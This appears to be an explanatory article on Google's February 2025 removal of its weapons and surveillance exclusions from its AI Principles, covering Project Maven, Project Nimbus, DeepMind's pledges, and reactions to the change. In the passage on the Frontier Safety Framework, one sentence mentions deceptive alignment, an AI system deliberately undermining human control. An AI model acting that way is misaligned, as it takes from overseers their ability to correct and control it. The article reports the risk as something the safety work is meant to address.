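# Google's February 2025 revision of its AI Principles and the end of its weapons and surveillance pledge

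## What did Google promise in 2018, and what did the promise cover?

Google's AI Principles are its public statement of how it decides what AI to build and sell. Google first published them on 7 June 2018 in a blog post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The post listed seven objectives for AI and four areas in which Google would not design or deploy it. The 2018 exclusions included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a new version without these exclusions on 4 February 2025.

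Much of Google's AI comes from Google DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged in 2023 with Google Brain, its other AI research group. DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he went from chief executive to chairman, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind's leaders had also made their own promises about military work, one of them four years before Google published its AI Principles.

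### Project Maven

The AI Principles came out of a staff revolt. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that an internal petition called on Pichai to cancel the work and to publish and enforce a clear policy. More than 4,000 employees signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018) quoted their position that Google "should not be in the business of war" and reported around a dozen resignations. Some later reports speak of dozens.

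Google's leaders held out at first, Nolan (2026) recalled in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Then, on 1 June, Google Cloud head Diane Greene told employees that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Common Dreams (2018) reported that Google also planned to publish guidelines on AI the following week. According to a staff email that Bloomberg News saw, Greene added that Google "will not pursue similar DoD [Department of Defense] contracts".

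Pichai's post followed six days later. It fell well short of ending Google's military work. Kelleher's (2018) headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a fair idea of how the post looked that day.

### The four exclusions and their limits

In the post, Pichai wrote that Google would not "design or deploy AI" in four areas. The first was technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm," though where there was "a material risk of harm," Google would proceed if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" and would "incorporate appropriate safety constraints." The second, the weapons clause, covered weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. The third, the surveillance clause, covered technologies "that gather or use information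 for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms." The fourth was technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

The first of these exclusions was narrower than it seems. "Overall harm" means harm after subtracting the benefits, and the qualifying sentence ("we believe") let Google judge that balance itself. The same benefit-risk test already appeared under the first of the seven objectives, where Google said it would go ahead if the "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". So a project that passed the general test would normally pass the first exclusion too, even if it seriously harmed some people.

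The weapons clause made no such exception for a project's benefits, however large, but its scope was limited. It plainly covered a missile guidance system. It plainly did not cover an army's payroll system or, on most readings, a general cloud service that an army rents, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of either. The word "implementation" widened the clause somewhat to include tools invented for a harmless purpose but then used mainly as weapons.

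Pichai's post did not mention Maven, and its wording leaves unclear whether the pledge covered the programme. The software's immediate purpose was to identify objects in drone video. But Silicon Republic described the programme's aim as including better strike accuracy, which a strict reader could call directly facilitating injury.

Google gave some guidance for such cases under the seventh objective, where it listed four factors it would weigh in judging likely uses: a technology's primary purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to harm, whether it was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and the nature of Google's own involvement. Under the last factor, Google separated general-purpose tools from custom solutions, a distinction that matters a good deal to the later argument over military contracts.

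The surveillance clause ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, which left Google to decide which norms counted and whether a given system broke them. Later accounts have overstated this clause more often than the others. VentureBeat, for example, wrote in 2025 that the old principles had explicitly banned developing AI "for weapons or surveillance".

Pichai closed the list by saying "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", which many people remember as the pledge itself. The statement was in the present tense and described what Google was doing in June 2018. In the same sentence, he said that Google would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said that Google would actively look for more ways to help. Google's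 *AI Principles*, the PDF edition, ends the four exclusions with the remark that "this list may evolve".

### Who applied the rules

Because the wording was so open, much depended on the people who interpreted it. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, described the early review process in a blog post that WinBuzzer summarised. A responsible innovation team handled day-to-day operations and initial assessments, and Google drew its reviewers from ethics, human rights, law, privacy and the social sciences. Google had completed 100 reviews by the time of the post. Walker said that most cases had aligned with the principles but acknowledged that reviewers had to make trade-offs when principles conflicted.

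By 2022, Google had two main channels for reviewing projects. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the central Responsible Innovation team conducted hundreds of reviews that year across research and products, while Google Cloud ran its own process with two types of assessment suited to business customers. Cloud was the part of Google that sold to governments, so its process was more directly relevant to any military sale. The central reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for a broader rework, and they also considered the harm of not launching a project. Most projects went ahead once the teams applied the reviewers' suggestions.

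These reviews had some effect. Google held back its image generator Imagen in 2022 because testing had found social biases, and it put its conversational model LaMDA through eleven reviews. However, the case studies in the update concern image generation, gender bias in translation and a scale of skin tones. They are good evidence of how Google handled fairness but reveal little about how it would have handled a weapons contract.

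The update is more informative about surveillance, and rather candid. Google did not pilot a company-wide framework for the surveillance clause until 2022, four years after Pichai's post. It conceded that there is "often international disagreement about what counts as surveillance" and that the concept of a norm differs between cultures and periods. With help from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy on business and human rights, Google settled on a minimum standard of four tests from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers were to look first at the end use (targeted, mass or indiscriminate surveillance, for instance), then at the user, and then at safeguards such as a contract term requiring faces to be blurred. A state agency tracing contacts might pass during a pandemic but would not in normal times. This is a reasonable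 way to run a review, but it means that two competent reviewers could read the same clause and disagree.

Google also faced commercial pressure. William Fitzgerald, a former member of its policy team, told a columnist in Business Standard that the company had been under intense pressure for years to take military contracts, and he recalled a visit by Patrick Shanahan, a former US deputy defense secretary, to the cloud business in Sunnyvale. Fitzgerald worked on policy rather than reviews, so his account is better evidence of the general pressure on Google than of how it made any particular decision.

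In early 2024 Google broke up the central team. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left, and Google moved 90% of the staff to the trust and safety group within its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The exclusions stayed on the website for another year, but the team that had built up the case history for interpreting them no longer existed in its old form.

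### DeepMind's separate commitments

When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory in 2014, they obtained a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported. This went much further than the AI Principles, because it depended on who the user was and had no "principal purpose" wording to dispute. The exact terms are less certain, because the promise is known from reporting and the reports vary. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes it as a bar on "military or weapons purposes". When Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that he had signed a contract with such a condition, Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the condition had existed.

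The promise weakened as DeepMind lost its independence. According to TIME, the founders had hoped an ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but it met only once, and Google then replaced it with the AI Principles. In 2021 the lab's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy. After that, Google included DeepMind's models in the cloud software it sold to governments and militaries. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," one DeepMind employee told the magazine.

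A second, public commitment came on 18 July 2018, six weeks after Pichai's post, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. DeepMind signed as an organisation and Hassabis as an individual, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* reported that his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed too. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) lists Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google's AI division and later the company's chief scientist, as another signatory.

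The pledge is strict but covers only a small class of weapons. Conn defined them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. She explicitly excluded the human-controlled drones of the time and systems that only defend against other weapons. The pledge would not have covered Maven or any other targeting software that leaves the final decision to an officer. But the signatories also promised not to support such weapons or the trade in them, which could cover a supplier that the weapons clause would not.

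### Back to defence work before 2025

In December 2022 the Defense Department chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, again making Google a potentially large Pentagon contractor. The four companies would share the widely reported $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien 2022). That figure was a ceiling, and the Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. Under Google's award notice, reproduced in AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, the Pentagon committed no money at signing and would pay through individual orders.

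The contract covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data, and extends to units in the field, which the military calls the tactical edge. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, singled out its value for a programme that links sensors and commanders across all the armed services, according to Lopez (2022), in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*. The contract did not obviously break the weapons clause, because Google was selling commercial cloud services with many uses, but the work was very different from veterans' healthcare.

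Project Nimbus, the cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon won from the Israeli government in 2021, caused far more trouble inside the company. Google has consistently said that Israeli ministries run workloads on its commercial cloud and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that it does not direct the work at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

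Reporters have since found documents that sit badly with each part of this:

- **The customers.** TIME reported in April 2024 that Google had a direct contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel's military. Israel also required its leading arms makers to buy cloud services through Nimbus, according to reporting by The Intercept that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Asked how this fitted its account, Google repeated its statement.
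- **The terms.** Google's general terms of service do not cover the deal, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). An "adjusted" set appears to apply instead, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted.
- **The oversight.** Before signing, Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with its software, the Asser Institute reported in an interview with León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who had reviewed some of the internal papers. The Intercept (2025) sent Google detailed questions on this point, and Google answered with a statement it had already used the year before.

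During the contract negotiations with Israel, BSR, the consultancy that later helped Google interpret the surveillance clause, advised Google not to provide AI to the Israeli military and to write the AI Principles into the contract so that they would bind Israel. Deccan Herald reported that Israel did not add the principles, though it accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The 2018 exclusions therefore limited what Google could design and deploy, but the customer was bound only by the contract. The documents do not establish that Google built a weapon for Israel, but they make it doubtful that Google could have found out if someone had used its tools for one.

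Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. According to TIME, which obtained a copy, they demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a new body to keep such users out in future. They argued that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles".

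The signatories read the AI Principles too broadly, since Pichai had kept military work open in the post that announced them. Their reading was much closer to the promise of 2014. They had a stronger case on Nimbus, where they pointed out that Google's statement did not deny that its technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One of them called the statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

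Three months later, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. Staff got their fullest answer at a company meeting in June 2024, when DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told them that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. In February 2025, Google removed the exclusions her assurance relied on.

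## What changed on 4 February 2025, and what reasons did Google give?

Google made the change in three places, none of which mentioned that it had deleted the weapons and surveillance pledge. According to Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance*, Google added a note to the top of Pichai's 2018 post that said "We've made updates to our AI Principles" and sent readers to its AI website for the current version. It published a new set of principles on that website and explained the change in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, the company's senior vice president for technology and society.

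A reader could easily miss the change in Google's post. The post covers the company's annual report on responsible AI and a new version of a safety framework before it turns to the AI Principles, and it never uses the words "weapons" or "surveillance". In the foreword to the annual report, *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, wrote only that the updated principles "reflect what we're learning as AI continues to advance rapidly".

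Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) covered the framework that morning. Other reporters soon noticed the missing text and asked about it. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson referred the news agency AFP to the blog post. Google also declined to answer The Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*.

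Google explained little, and some of the coverage made the old pledge sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) described a ban on AI tools "that could be used for weapons or surveillance technologies", which would have ruled out most of Google's cloud business. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported that Google had removed a section "that prohibited military use". The old principles had no such section, and Pichai had promised to look for more military work other than weapons.

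### The two texts compared

The table sets Google's 2018 wording beside the text that Google published in 2025.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-risk test | Proceed where "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Proceed where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Overall harm | Excluded, unless benefits substantially outweigh the risks | "Safeguards to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
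| Weapons | Excluded where the "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Excluded where it violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Excluded where a technology's "purpose contravenes" widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence "to align with user goals, social responsibility" and those principles |
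| Social benefit | First objective: "Be socially beneficial" | No such heading; the first principle is "Bold innovation" |
| Accountability | Opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" | "Feedback mechanisms" |
| Privacy | "Notice and consent", with control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Judging likely uses | Four factors, including general-purpose or custom work | No factors listed |
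| Intellectual property | No mention | "Respecting intellectual property rights" |

Google kept the benefit-risk test almost word for word, and the *Responsible AI Progress Report* calls it "core" to the principles. Google dropped the words "we believe", which makes little difference because Google itself still weighs the benefits against the risks. Under the 2018 principles, a project that passed the test could still fall under an exclusion, but the 2025 text has no exclusions to apply after the test.

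The 2018 principles excluded any technology whose purpose contravened international law or human rights. The 2025 text still mentions both, but the test is now whether Google has set up suitable oversight to align with several things, the first of which is what the user wants. These will rarely conflict when the user is a school or a hospital, but they can when it is an army or an interior ministry, and the text sets no order of priority for a reviewer to follow.

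*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little too harsh, because the old exclusion was based only on a system's purpose and so could miss one with an innocent purpose and abusive effects, while proper due diligence would cover effects too. Still, the 2025 text is a much weaker ground for refusing a customer, since it does not commit Google to turning anything down if due diligence finds problems.

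In the last edition before the change, Google described the principles as work to "establish specific application areas we will not pursue". The 2025 text contains no sentence about what Google will not do. It also does not announce defence work or mention the military, weapons or national security.

The revision replaced fixed exclusions with case-by-case judgement. Suppose a defence ministry asks Google to write software that steers an attack drone onto its target. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could reject the request by citing the weapons clause, whatever the ministry's reasons. The reviewer now has to weigh those reasons, such as deterrence or fewer casualties among the ministry's own troops, against the foreseeable risks. Google may well still refuse, but if it accepts, an outsider who learns of the contract can no longer cite a published rule against it.

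Removing the weapons clause changed the most, because that clause came closest to a plain prohibition. The overall-harm and surveillance exclusions had already left a good deal to Google's judgement.

### The case Hassabis and Manyika made

One reason Hassabis and Manyika gave was that AI has become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use and that is growing "as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet itself". Another was that common standards have since appeared. They wrote that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and individual democracies have published frameworks, and that Google now bases its own progress report on one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

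They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wrote that companies and governments that share these values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". They gave this as the "backdrop" for updating Google's principles.

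"Backdrop" is accurate because the paragraphs describe circumstances without connecting them to any of the 2018 exclusions. Readers have to work out for themselves whether those circumstances justify the deletion.

Google's claim about general-purpose technology reflects a real difficulty. When Google sells the same model to a bank and an army, it cannot say in advance what the model is for, so a clause about "principal purpose" is hard to apply. This problem had already come up with Project Nimbus. But it concerns products that the weapons clause mostly did not cover. Google knows when it is designing a weapon, so the spread of chatbots does not make a promise not to design one harder to keep.

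The appeal to shared standards is weaker. NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Google has also certified the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Both concern how a company handles risk, but neither lists products to refuse, so they do not replace the exclusions. Google had also previously seen no conflict between shared standards and the exclusions. In its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*, Google welcomed the beginnings of a shared international framework, citing NIST and ISO among others, and it kept the exclusions for another year.

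The remaining reasons are competition and democracy. They could support a serious case for narrowing or removing the weapons clause: rivals of the democracies are putting AI into their weapons, deterrence depends on having weapons at least as good, and the democracies are weaker if the handful of companies with the best AI refuse weapons work. Hassabis and Manyika did not make that case. They wrote of supporting national security, which Google was already doing. Pichai's post had left room for noncombat work, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported at the time, and the 2022 Pentagon cloud contract came under the same text.

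Even with its gaps filled in, the argument supports removing only the weapons exclusion. It does not explain why a democracy would need surveillance that violates accepted norms. It is an even weaker reason to remove the human rights exclusion, since Hassabis and Manyika named respect for human rights as one of the values that should guide the democracies' lead. Google's new principles also do not limit which governments it may supply, to democracies or otherwise. If the aim was to let Google help arm democracies, it could have added a sentence permitting that and kept the other three exclusions.

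Competition was hardly a new consideration. Pichai closed the 2018 post by recalling the 2004 founders' letter, which said Google would take a long-term view "even if it means making short-term tradeoffs". The most obvious such tradeoff for a weapons pledge is losing contracts to less scrupulous rivals. By 2025 Google may have changed its estimate of how much it was losing, or of what was at stake for the democracies, but the 2025 post gives no such estimate.

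"Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis told Axios the following week at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "We're the same people who we were yesterday." He said the technology had changed, particularly large language models, and added that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm".

That last assurance restates the benefit-risk test, which Google had kept. The claim about intent is harder to reconcile with the edit. If Google still did not intend to build weapons, it could have kept the weapons clause with no drawback, unless it wanted the freedom to change its mind or found the clause awkward for work it did intend to take. Either reason would be understandable. Hassabis may also have meant only that Google was still acting in good faith, which is compatible with a change of policy but gives outsiders much less to check.

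### What the post still promised

Google's most concrete commitments are in the blog post, and some go further than the new principles. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would focus on work that fits its mission and expertise and that will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". "Stay consistent with" is firmer than the principles' "align with", and the sentence does not mention user goals. It is odd that Google put the stronger wording in a blog post rather than in the principles themselves.

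In the post, Google also promised to consider whether a project requires "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". This was already one of the four factors in the 2018 principles. The post does not present the other three as factors to weigh.

Google does not say in the post whether it examines bespoke work more closely than general-purpose products. Presumably it does, because bespoke work involves Google more directly in whatever the customer does. That approach made sense when a general-purpose tool meant storage or an image classifier, and an army needed custom engineering to put it to military use. It works less well for a model that can write code, read satellite pictures and summarise intercepted messages without modification. As general products improve, military customers need less bespoke work, so more of their use would receive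 less scrutiny.

The safety framework that Google announced in the same post deals with different dangers from the exclusions, so it does not replace them. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced version 2.0 of the protocols for its most capable models. The protocols centre on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could help cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. At one such level, a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause a mass-casualty event using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. Others concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each level, Google DeepMind recommends how strongly to guard the model against theft. Before general release, a governance body must also approve a "safety case", a written argument that the developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable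 level. The new version added an early approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

Little of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) bears on selling AI to an army. It defines misuse as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm", and "threat actor" does not usually mean a defence ministry with a signed contract. The safety-case requirement applies to public releases "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions", so it would not clearly cover a model that Google supplied to a single military customer on a closed network. The framework is also meant to enable deployment "consistent with our AI Principles", which no longer excluded weapons. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework twice, in September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s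 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The April version keeps the same definition of misuse.

### What customers may not do

Hassabis and Manyika also pointed to Google's product policies and terms of use, which include "prohibitions like illegal use of our services". Unlike the AI Principles, these rules bind customers, but they don't limit what Google itself may build.

Google's Cloud Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers to engage in or encourage illegal activity, including "terrorism or violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". Because violence is listed as an example of illegal activity, the natural reading is that the clause does not cover lawful military force, although the phrase alone could describe most of what an army does in a war. The policy also bars any "invasive" purpose, which might cover some surveillance, but it does not define the word. None of these terms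 was a response to the deletion. The violence clause was already in an earlier version (Google, 2023), and Google (2026) repeated it.

The standard Google Cloud Terms of Service come closer to a weapons rule. A 2025 version barred customers from using Google's services for "High Risk Activities" or for anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military goods and technical data. That would keep much weapons engineering off the standard service. However, the terms do not apply to customers that have signed a separate offline agreement with Google, and a large government contract would probably involve one. Under the standard terms, a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy has 24 hours to fix the violation after Google asks, after which Google may suspend the service. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, an automated record of changes to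 the terms, shows that Google extended the restrictions to AI agents in October 2026.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) separately bars users from generating content that facilitates violence or that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". As written, the monitoring ban is stricter than the old surveillance clause because it does not depend on international norms. But Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, so the benefit-risk test applies here too.

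Google did not change its customers' terms when it revised the principles. In its log of changes to its cloud terms, the entries nearest to 4 February 2025 concern a new contracting entity in Mexico and the list of countries for a networking product.

The weapons clause remained for a while in Google's policy for Google Maps Platform, the service that lets other companies build on its maps. That policy (Google, 2025) barred customers from helping with the "offensive use" of weapons and otherwise copied the 2018 clause almost word for word. Google last modified the policy on 27 January 2025, eight days before it deleted the clause from its principles. Some time after February 2026, Google moved the Maps rules into its general cloud policy and rewrote the weapons rule, which now forbids Maps customers to help with the use of weapons only if that use is illegal or likely to be.

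The revision replaced a rule based on a weapon's purpose with one based on whether its use is legal. Google may still restrict the use of Maps in some lawful weapons, though. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in June 2026 Google added weaponry to the "High Risk Activities" in its Maps terms, a category for uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone.

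## How did employees, human rights groups, politicians and commentators respond?

Parul Koul of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had dropped the pledge without input from its employees. The union represents some of the staff of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

Pichai's 2018 post gives this complaint some basis. He promised "a commitment to internal and external engagement" and, in the same sentence, "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The second promise allowed the revision, and a later edition of the principles warned that the list of exclusions might evolve, though few readers would have taken that to mean going from four exclusions to none. Companies rarely consult staff about which customers to serve, but Google could have asked for views without giving anyone a veto.

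Staff put 93 questions about the pledge to executives at an all-staff meeting on 12 February 2025, eight days after the change. Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, answered that the "strict prohibitions" of 2018 did not fit well with the more nuanced conversations Google was now having.

Walker was franker than Google had been in its blog post, acknowledging that the company had dropped prohibitions and had found them awkward. He also had a point about general-purpose models, whose uses are hard to specify in advance. However, a prohibition is supposed to rule out some requests without discussion, and Walker's remark does not explain why Google would want to discuss a request for, say, a missile guidance system.

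How many employees objected is unclear. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) described three critical memes that were among the most popular posts on the company's internal message board the day after the revision. One showed Pichai searching Google for "how to become weapons contractor?" Langley cautioned that only a handful of Google's more than 180,000 employees had posted the memes, and that some of their colleagues might favour defence work. In 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed the petition against Project Maven. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that the lack of a significant backlash was itself worrying (*Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*).

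But the quiet is weak evidence that employees approved. A Google employee wrote in The Nation (2025) that after sit-ins against Project Nimbus the year before, Google had fired 50 workers, including many who had not directly taken part. Donig pointed out in *A Vanishing Act* that staff also had fewer other jobs to go to than in earlier disputes. Resignations and larger protests came in 2026.

### Weapons, surveillance and who answers for mistakes

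Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team and was by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, predicted that "Google will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The word "directly" is apt because the weapons clause had never kept Google from selling armies tools that contribute indirectly to killing. The deletion allowed Google to build weapons but did not show that it planned to.

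Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* warned that militaries using such tools rely on incomplete or faulty data and flawed calculations, which raises the risk to civilians, and that digital tools make it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions. For example, if software flags a building as a target, an officer approves the strike within seconds, and the people inside turn out to be civilians, the officer can blame the software, while its developer can reply that a human made the decision.

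Defenders of military AI would answer that tired analysts make mistakes too. Defense One's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* (2025) noted that officials had always presented Maven as a way to help human operators make sense of huge volumes of data under pressure. Such a tool could reduce errors, and the officer who orders a strike remains legally responsible for it. Whether the tool prevents more errors than it causes depends on its design and on how much time the officer has to check its output. Human Rights Watch gave no figures on error rates, so its argument is a good reason for caution about targeting software but not for opposing all military AI.

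Olson warned in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* that automated systems on opposing sides could respond to one another faster than diplomats could intervene. She was also troubled that Hassabis had put his name to the change after signing the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, a promise that she said "hasn't counted for much". That criticism is unfair on the evidence of February 2025, because deleting the weapons clause did not commit Google to building the fully autonomous weapons that the pledge covered.

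Human Rights Watch described the old text loosely. It reported a promise not to develop AI "for use in weapons", but that phrase comes from Pichai's remark about what Google was doing in 2018, not from the list of exclusions. It also reported a promise not to develop AI whose primary purpose is surveillance. The actual clause excluded technology for surveillance that violated international norms, whether or not surveillance was its primary purpose. The Human Rights Watch version is therefore too broad, because it includes surveillance within those norms, and too narrow, because it leaves out technology that has another primary purpose.

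Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) dropped the qualifiers altogether and wrote of a prohibition on using AI to develop "weapons and surveillance tools". Matt Mahmoudi, its researcher on AI and human rights, gave three examples of what Google could now sell. The 2018 exclusions would have treated them differently:

- **Drones for "semi-automated signature strikes"**, which are attacks on people chosen for their pattern of behaviour rather than their known identity. The weapons clause plainly covered a drone built for this.
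- **Mass surveillance.** The clause turned on international norms, but indiscriminate monitoring would have struggled to pass the tests of necessity and proportionality that Google's reviewers had adopted.
- **Software that generates targets.** Whether this "directly facilitates" injury is the question that Maven had already left open.

Amnesty International also asked Google to "recommit" to not developing or selling systems that "could enable serious human rights violations". Google had never promised that much, since its 2018 exclusion covered only technologies whose purpose was at odds with human rights. Amnesty's wording would cover even an ordinary database, which could enable serious violations if a secret police force used it.

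The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and campaign group, was the most careful of the three groups. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) correctly said that Google had promised not to develop "certain surveillance systems". EPIC mainly objected that Google had replaced its commitments with imprecise language about protecting people and supporting national security. Google did little to answer this, and did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it would place any limits on the applications of its AI.

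### Was the pledge ever reliable?

Some critics of Google thought little had been lost. Timnit Gebru, who had led the ethical AI team with Mitchell, believed the pledge had never been reliable. Donig, a research fellow at the non-profit All Tech Is Human, argued that if a company can overturn its principles overnight by deleting a web page, "they never really were constraints in the first place".

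Donig's inference is too quick, because a rule can bind until someone repeals it, as most laws do. Some evidence also suggests that Google's rule did bind. Langley wrote that Google's restrictions on weapons work had kept it out of military deals that Amazon and Microsoft signed, and Defense One reported that Google lost the chance to compete for other important Pentagon contracts by leaving Maven. Defence supporters would also have had no reason to welcome the pledge's removal if it had had no effect.

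The sceptics have a stronger case on enforcement, because nobody outside management could hold Google to the exclusions. Human Rights Watch conceded that it was unclear how far Google had followed its own principles, but said workers had at least been able to cite them. Computer Weekly reported that staff and Palestinian activists invoked the AI Principles against Project Nimbus in September 2022, but Google kept the contract.

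Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Donig and Olson all concluded that governments should legislate. Olson was the most specific, calling for human oversight of every military AI system, a ban on weapons that select targets without human approval, systems that auditors can inspect, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The law could do part of what the clause did on surveillance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights pointed out that the European Union's AI Act bans live facial recognition in public places, with very narrow exceptions, and imposes strict duties on several other uses. But the Act excludes military applications. Humanitarian law covers those, and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue collateral damage. These rules govern the use of force and do not list products for a software company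 to refuse.

New treaties on military AI also look unlikely to fill the gap soon. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, European ministers and campaigners complained that a few powerful states, including the United States, Britain and Israel, were holding back binding controls on AI weapons, according to Computer Weekly. Two of those three governments were already Google customers for defence or national cloud work. Human Rights Watch said that voluntary rules are a poor substitute for law, but there was no such law on AI weapons.

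### The case for helping democracies defend themselves

Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, told a conference of military veterans in San Francisco two days after the change that he was "very glad" of it. TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge* reported that the Maven protests had baffled him. He asked how an American company could "refuse to help our own service people" who were willing to shed blood for the country. He argued that the real key to American AI safety was competing with China, and expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield".

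This complaint is wrong about the AI Principles, because Pichai had offered the military help with everything from cybersecurity to search and rescue. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, in Ng's newsletter, made a similar mistake when it described the old commitments as ruling out military applications "beyond non-lethal uses like communications, logistics, and medicine". The text excluded weapons and a few other things, which left many military applications open beyond the kinds the newsletter listed.

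The newsletter's underlying argument is stronger than its account of the history. It argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves, so people who live in them have a responsibility to support those who take the risks, and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away". Anyone who accepts that a democracy may fight a just war will find it hard to explain why its soldiers should have worse weapons than their opponents.

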